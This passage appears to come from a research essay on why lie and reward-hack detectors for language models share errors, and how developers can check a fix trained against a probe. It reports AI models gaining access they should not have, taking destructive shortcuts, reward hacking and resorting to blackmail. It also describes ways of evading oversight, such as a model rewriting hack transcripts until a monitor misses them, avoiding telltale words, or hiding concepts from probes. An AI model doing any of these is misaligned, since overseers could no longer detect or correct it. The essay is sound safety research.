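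Detectors trained on the same data can fail in the same way. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained five kinds of probe on the same 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset of lies. The five included simple linear probes, one that allowed for interactions between activations, and one designed to ignore whether a sentence was negated. The paper then tested them on other lies told by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. In one test, the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. All five probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

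The activations did contain the information. A probe that read them after a follow-up question about deception, and was fitted to half of that test's own examples, scored about 0.95 on the other half. The five probes failed because they had all learned from lies that the model represented differently. Moustafa and colleagues also compared ordinary activations with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 27B, and on the same test a simple probe scored 0.35 with the activations and 0.31 with the features. If a developer guided a fix with one of these probes and checked it with the other, both would be wrong about the same lies, even though they would seem to be different tools.

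Reading a different layer can help, but not reliably. On the false denials, the five probes did about as badly a fifth of the way through the network as two thirds of the way through. On a test in which the model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, the simple probe scored 0.64 at the earlier layer and 0.31 at the later one. When two probes read the same layer, any change that training makes to its activations reaches both. Moving one probe to a later layer protects it only partly, because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

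Detectors from different teams, trained on different data, can still learn to detect the same wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested whether lie probes had partly learned to detect disobedience, since a model trained to be honest is usually breaking its instructions when it lies. The researchers asked simple questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Of nine probes based on earlier work, eight scored below 0.4, which means they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful. Cundy and Gleave's probe scored 0.03, and a version of Anthropic's one-question probe scored 0.05. The ninth scored 0.96 but ranked cases backwards on another test. A developer could train on one of the eight, hold out another, and still have no protection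 against a model whose lies follow instructions.

The definition of a lie can also affect whether detectors are independent. The same researchers told models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The answer could also be considered sincere, because the character believes it. One probe reads the model's activations at its reply to the question "Did you lie?" Its AUROC was 0.90 when the honest answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, but fell to 0.33 when the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's instructions. If the guiding and held-out detectors both track the character's beliefs, both may pass a model that has learned to tell falsehoods in character.

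More careful training data can remove a known confusion. Adding questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer produced a probe that scored 0.98 on the characters' answers, even when both kinds of answer followed the same instructions. It also scored 1.00 on the bracket test, which its training data was designed to help it pass. But in Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 on the characters' answers. Something else must have misled it, and a developer can't deliberately vary that factor in the training data until someone identifies it.

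Shared labels are harder to notice because they can make both detectors look accurate. The hallucination study used Gemini's verdicts both to train the probes and to measure the result, so a mistake in those verdicts could have carried through every stage. Good labels may be scarce for strategic deception, where a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far are useful but not sufficient alone. Two teams working independently may therefore build detectors that depend on the same doubtful examples.

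A probe and a text monitor may rely on the same words, because a model computes its activations from text. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most revealing words. A model that learned to avoid those words to evade a text monitor could also evade such a probe, without changing how it represents intent. A probe is more independent of the monitor if it detects something the text does not reveal, which a developer can test with pairs of examples that use the same vocabulary but differ in intent.

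Text monitors are a further source of overlap because they are usually language models themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that set, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. One pair of models from different companies agreed on more than 99% of their shared errors, though neither company had announced any connection.

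These errors affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that language models used as judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from spotting reward hacks, so the percentages may not carry over to monitors. But both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues saw this even between models from different companies. A developer who replaces a weak held-out grader with a strong one will probably get fewer errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to match those of the model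 that guided the fix.

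## Designing a check that the fix has not compromised

Held-out detectors can share the guiding detector's errors, so a developer also needs to examine what the changed model writes and measure how well each detector works on that model. For example, a developer might want a model to make fewer false claims in long answers. A probe uses the activations of the model being trained to estimate whether each claim is false, and its score is used as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Before training, 20% of the model's claims are false. The probe catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, so it flags 20% of all claims. After training, it flags 9.5%. If its error rates hadn't changed, about 6% of claims would now be false.

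### Deciding what counts as success

The developer should settle the criterion before training, because afterwards they could easily choose whichever measure improved. Suppose the target is that no more than 10% of claims are false. People check one random claim from each of 400 answers, and the fix passes if they find at most 48 false ones (12%). A model that has reached 10% would pass about 92% of the time, one that has got only halfway, to 15%, would pass about 5% of the time, and an unchanged model would almost never pass.

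Taking one claim per answer matters because errors cluster within answers. A model that gets a court case wrong will often make several false claims about it, so 400 claims from a handful of answers would be much weaker evidence than 400 claims from 400 answers.

The criterion also needs a limit on side effects. A model can make fewer false claims by saying less, or by withdrawing true claims, as Gemma did when the probes in the hallucination study wrongly flagged them. The developer could require that the number of true claims per answer fall by no more than 5%. They should also write down what they will do if the fix fails.

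### Keeping questions, labels and tools apart

The developer needs four groups of questions: one to fit the probe, one to train the model, one to compare versions of the fix, and one that nobody uses until the end. If several questions concern the same person or case, splitting them at random is not enough, because the model could learn facts about that case and improve on the final questions without becoming more careful in general. Testing the model on a subject kept out of training would show whether the improvement extends to new subjects.

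Anthropic describes a similar split in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Its outermost checks are monitoring during training, audits of the model, and monitoring after deployment. Staff do not train against these checks or use them to compare fixes. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it and try out fixes on that. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. For example, to stop models resorting to blackmail in agent tasks, Anthropic used data that looked very different from the evaluation.

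The same separation should apply to the labels. If a language model labelled the claims used to fit the probe, it should not also judge the final answers. Preferably, people should judge them by looking up each claim. A second language model would be cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment, in which very similar models act as judges.

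### Counting false claims without the probe

Suppose the people checking the 400 claims find 36 false ones, or 9%. The fix passes, though it reduced false claims by less than the probe's estimate of 6% implied. Judged against the same labels, the probe flagged 18 of the 364 true claims, still about 5%, but only 20 of the 36 false ones. The estimate was too low because the probe's recall has fallen from 80% to about 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%.

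So the fix worked, but it also damaged the probe. The developer can release the model but should no longer rely on the probe's old error rates when monitoring it.

The interval is wide because only 36 false claims were left to measure recall on, and a better fix would leave even fewer. If it left 1% of claims false, the sample would contain about four false ones. Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by sampling. If people check n random responses and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a fault that occurs more than once in 10,000 responses therefore means checking about 30,000 and finding none.

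For rare faults, people can use a detector to find the responses most worth reading. Redwood Research argues that this is one of the main uses of internal evidence, because few people would make large sacrifices because of a suspicious probe reading unless it led to bad behaviour they could understand. People have to limit the search, though, since enough optimisation pressure may make any model look misaligned. Responses found this way should not be added to the random sample, because they would distort the estimated rate.

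### Planting faults to test the detector

When few natural errors remain, the developer can create some. The easiest way is to take correct answers, change one fact in each, and run the trained model over the altered text. If the probe flags 80 of 100 altered claims, its recall on such claims is probably between 71% and 87%. But the model did not write these errors, and its activations may differ when it invents a fact itself.

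To test whether the detectors would notice a failed fix, the developer could train a copy of the fixed model to make false claims again, then run every detector on it. This test may be too easy, because ordinary retraining could bring back the activations that the probe already recognises. For a harder test, the developer could reward the copy for convincing false claims and penalise high scores from the guiding probe, until the copy makes many false claims that the probe misses. If a held-out detector cannot catch this copy, a clean result from that detector on the real model is little evidence that the fix worked.

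In Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*, researchers planted a more general fault. They taught a model that reward models make 52 exploitable errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They tested it on the remaining five and on new errors introduced at test time. The errors had nothing in common except that reward models score them highly, so a model that exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit had learned to seek high scores in general. A developer could test a fix in a similar way by planting false claims about ten subjects in a model, applying the fix to eight, and measuring the other two.

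Planted faults can show that a tool misses too many faults for a clean result to mean much. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on audits of a model with a planted tendency to please reward models. Auditors who had a tool that translates activations into written descriptions, but not the training data, identified this cause in 12% of runs. With conversation or sparse autoencoders alone, they almost never did. Even if the tool never raised a false alarm, one audit that found nothing would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, in favor of the fault being absent. A positive finding is much more useful, provided that somebody verifies it. The tool's descriptions got the general topic right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time.

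Anthropic's risk update reports a fuller test of a detector, one that monitors reinforcement learning. The monitor caught about 90% of realistic reward hacks often enough for staff to rate them as a severe issue. One hack it did not reliably catch was giving a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it, which is close to the fault in this example. It missed another because an inoculation prompt, which was meant to limit the damage from reward hacking, had described the behaviour as permissible.

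The company also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks to make them harder to detect. A single attempt lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could use the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. The second test would be more realistic than the first for a developer who did train against a detector.

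### Setting the threshold again

Recall can fall from 80% to 56% in two ways. In this example, the probe's scores for true and false claims are assumed to follow normal distributions, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart before training. If training lowers every score by 0.7 standard deviations, recall at the old threshold falls to 56%, but false alarms also fall, from 5% to about 1%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the original performance. If training lowers only the scores of false claims, false alarms stay at 5%, and regaining 80% recall would mean flagging about 17% of true claims.

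The claim checkers found that the false alarm rate was still about 5%, so the example fits the second case. This part of the diagnosis needs only true claims, which are plentiful even after a very good fix. The developer can also use these claims to set a new threshold, but must then measure recall again on separate false claims. Otherwise the new threshold could hide a failed detector, as with the model that praised its own code.

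### What a retrained probe adds

If the old probe has lost recall, the developer can fit a new one to the changed model's activations. If the new probe does much better, the information has moved to another direction, as it appeared to do for toxicity in Wehner and Fritz's penalised models. The new probe may also replace the old one as a monitor.

Retraining the detector is difficult because it requires labelled bad cases. If 9% of claims are false, people would have to check about 5,600 to find 500 false ones. To find 500 cases of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses, they would have to read five million. Retraining therefore helps least where the behaviour is rare or hidden, and using the old detector to label hidden cases would pass its blind spots on to the new one.

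The developer can partly avoid this problem when the text alone determines whether an answer is faulty. A false statement about a court case is false whichever model wrote it, so the developer can run old labelled answers through the changed model and fit the new probe to the resulting activations. However, the changed model might never write such answers, and its own errors may produce different activations. The method is less suited to lies, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, and training may have changed that.

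If a retrained probe finds nothing, the information may be gone, but the model may also now encode it nonlinearly, or the probe may have had too few examples. If the probe does find the information, the fix may still have worked, because a model might represent that a claim is false in order to avoid making it. Neither result is conclusive, so people still have to count the false claims the model makes.

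### Refreshing the probe during training

Retraining a probe once, after the fix, puts no pressure on the model. Training against a probe that is refreshed every 100 steps does, so Nanda worries about this more than about training against a fixed probe, though he grants that it would probably make the training more effective. If the developer retrains the probe whenever the concept moves to a new direction, the concept can stay undetected only in a form that no probe of that kind can read.

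A commenter replied that Nanda had not justified treating the second probe differently from the first. Training against a probe can have three outcomes. The model may change its behaviour as intended, move the concept to where a refreshed probe can still read it, or move it to where a refreshed probe can't. Nanda is sometimes willing to take that risk once. The commenter argued that if the concept moves to another readable direction, the most likely result of a second round is that it moves to yet another one, so the developer faces roughly the same risk as before. Nanda answered that repeated refreshing would eventually make the concept unreadable.

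Even if the commenter is right about a single round, the risk grows with repetition. A 1% chance per refresh that the concept becomes unreadable gives a total chance of about 39% over 50 refreshes. But each refresh may also have some chance of making the model give up the behaviour, after which hiding it has no further benefit. If that chance is 9% per refresh and the other stays at 1%, real fixes will outnumber unreadable faults by nine to one in the long run. Nobody knows these chances for a large model. The existing evidence is mixed, since a toy network moved a feature into nonlinear form but harmfulness stayed readable in some language models.

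Refreshing the probe therefore replaces a fault that a new probe could find with some mixture of real fixes and faults that a new probe could not find. A developer fixing false claims might accept that, because people can check claims without a probe. Refreshing is much riskier when the fault is a concealed aim, because the probe may be the only evidence available.

### Putting the direction back

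In a causal test, the developer changes the model's activations and observes what the model does. If the fix lowered the reading along one direction, the developer can add that direction back while the model answers questions. If false claims return, the later layers can still turn that direction into false claims, and the right prompt might undo the fix, as happened after inoculation.

However, the test does not show whether the behaviour has gone. In the two-number model from earlier, the behaviour depends on x + y. Adding 2 to x raises the behaviour from 0 to 2 in a model that was fixed, at (0, 0), and from 2 to 4 in a model where training only moved the behaviour to y, at (0, 2). The increase is the same, so people can tell the two models apart only by their starting levels, which they have to measure from the text. If training had instead stopped the later layers from using x, adding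 it back would change nothing, but the model might still produce the behaviour through y.

Steering can also create a fault in a model that did not have one. OpenAI made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned by increasing one feature, so bad behavior under steering does not prove that a fix failed. The developer should apply the same steering, and steering of equal strength in random directions, to a comparison model that never had the fault. If the fixed model shows the fault under much weaker steering than the comparison model does, it probably retains some of the fault.

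Developers can't reliably infer a direction's effect from its name. Anthropic derived directions for emotions in Mythos Preview from stories about characters who felt those emotions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, adding the directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and adding those for negative emotions made them less common. A developer who assumed that a "calm" or "happy" direction was safe could have been wrong.

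Another causal test checks whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers suppress the activations that represent being tested and measure the behaviour again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, some measures of alignment worsened. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that the same kind of suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. If suppression changes nothing, the result is less informative, because the model may represent being tested in some way the researchers did not suppress.

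| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The guiding probe flags fewer claims | That training left the probe's readings unchanged | Whether the claims or only the activations changed |
| People find few false claims on unused questions | That the improvement exists only in the probe's readings | Rare errors, untested subjects and different behaviour outside tests |
| A held-out detector finds little and catches planted faults | That it is blind to those kinds of fault | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
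| Recall is still high at a new threshold | That the detector has lost its ability to rank cases | Bad cases unlike those used to measure recall |
| A retrained probe does no better than the old one | A simple move to another direction, given enough labels | Nonlinear forms |
| Adding the direction back has no effect | That later layers still act on that direction | The same behaviour through other directions |
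| Suppressing signs of test awareness has no effect | That good behaviour depended on those activations | Other ways of representing a test |

### One final check or several

Checking only once, at the end of training, gives developers the least opportunity to tune the training to the check, but a run that goes wrong early can continue to the end unnoticed. It also shows only each detector's final state. In the Aether experiment, detectors that lost accuracy usually did so gradually, so a few earlier checks could have revealed the decline. But Yudelson notes that developers who see those earlier results may start adjusting the training to improve them.

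Testing many versions of a fix can quickly weaken a check. By the earlier numbers, a version that gets only halfway has about a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests ten such versions, each on a new sample, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and with 150 versions a pass is almost certain. Automated research can produce that many. In one run described in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts at making a small model less deceptive. The final attempt closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score, and after so many attempts, the project's held-out benchmarks matter for judging that result.

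A developer can get some of the benefit of early checks without this drawback by saving copies of the model throughout training and running the reserved check on all of them afterwards. The results would show when a detector began to fail, but too late to influence the run. The criterion should still apply only to the final copy, because choosing the copy with the best result would introduce another selection effect.

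If the developer needs to stop a bad run early, the reserved check can serve as an alarm. The developer sets the check dates and the stopping rule beforehand, and ends the run if it fails a check rather than adjusting the training. The people adjusting the training learn from the check only whether the run continues. Everything else they need should come from a separate set of development questions, and a program such as Thresholdout could limit what they learn from that set as well.

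Once the developer has studied the false claims that caused a failure, the questions that prompted them belong in the development set, and the next version of the fix needs to be tested on new questions. A held-out detector is harder to replace than test questions, so the developer should record each decision that its readings influenced.

### How Anthropic separates its checks from training

Anthropic's 2026 documents describe much of this separation and some failures to maintain it. The April risk update states that the company does not train against any monitoring of chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. First, some of the model's training data came from earlier models' transcripts that had passed through filters with access to the chain of thought. Second, the technical error mentioned earlier let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of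 reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model's reasoning.

Neither exception exposed activations to training, so the company's internal probes remained formally separate from it. But the chain-of-thought error repeated an earlier one, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error. A policy of keeping a detector out of training depends on the engineering that enforces it. A developer would benefit from testing that engineering too, for instance by planting a harmless marker in the detector's output and confirming that no reward depends on it.

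Anthropic also lets its checks influence training indirectly. In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gained access it should not have had or took destructive shortcuts. Staff added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. They did not compare versions of these tasks on any evaluation, and they deliberately made the tasks different from both the evaluations and the situations where the behaviour had occurred. The tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so a more covert version of the behaviour would have earned nothing extra. In the two-number model, this makes k close to zero during that part of training.

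Internal readings enter the process in a similar way. *Section 4b*, another summary of the system card, describes how Anthropic used features of Mythos Preview's activations to monitor training transcripts. If a reading leads staff to repair a training task, it has helped guide the fix, even if it only suggested an idea. Anthropic judges the overall risk of overfitting its alignment evaluations to be low, but acknowledges that frequent adjustment against an evaluation can overfit it, much as direct training can.

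Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports its analysis of activations under the reliability of the alignment assessment, separately from the main behavioural audit. That suits a tool with an uncertain error rate, because the analysis can cast doubt on a good behavioural result but isn't needed to establish it. The results can still be hard to use. For Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company offered little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.
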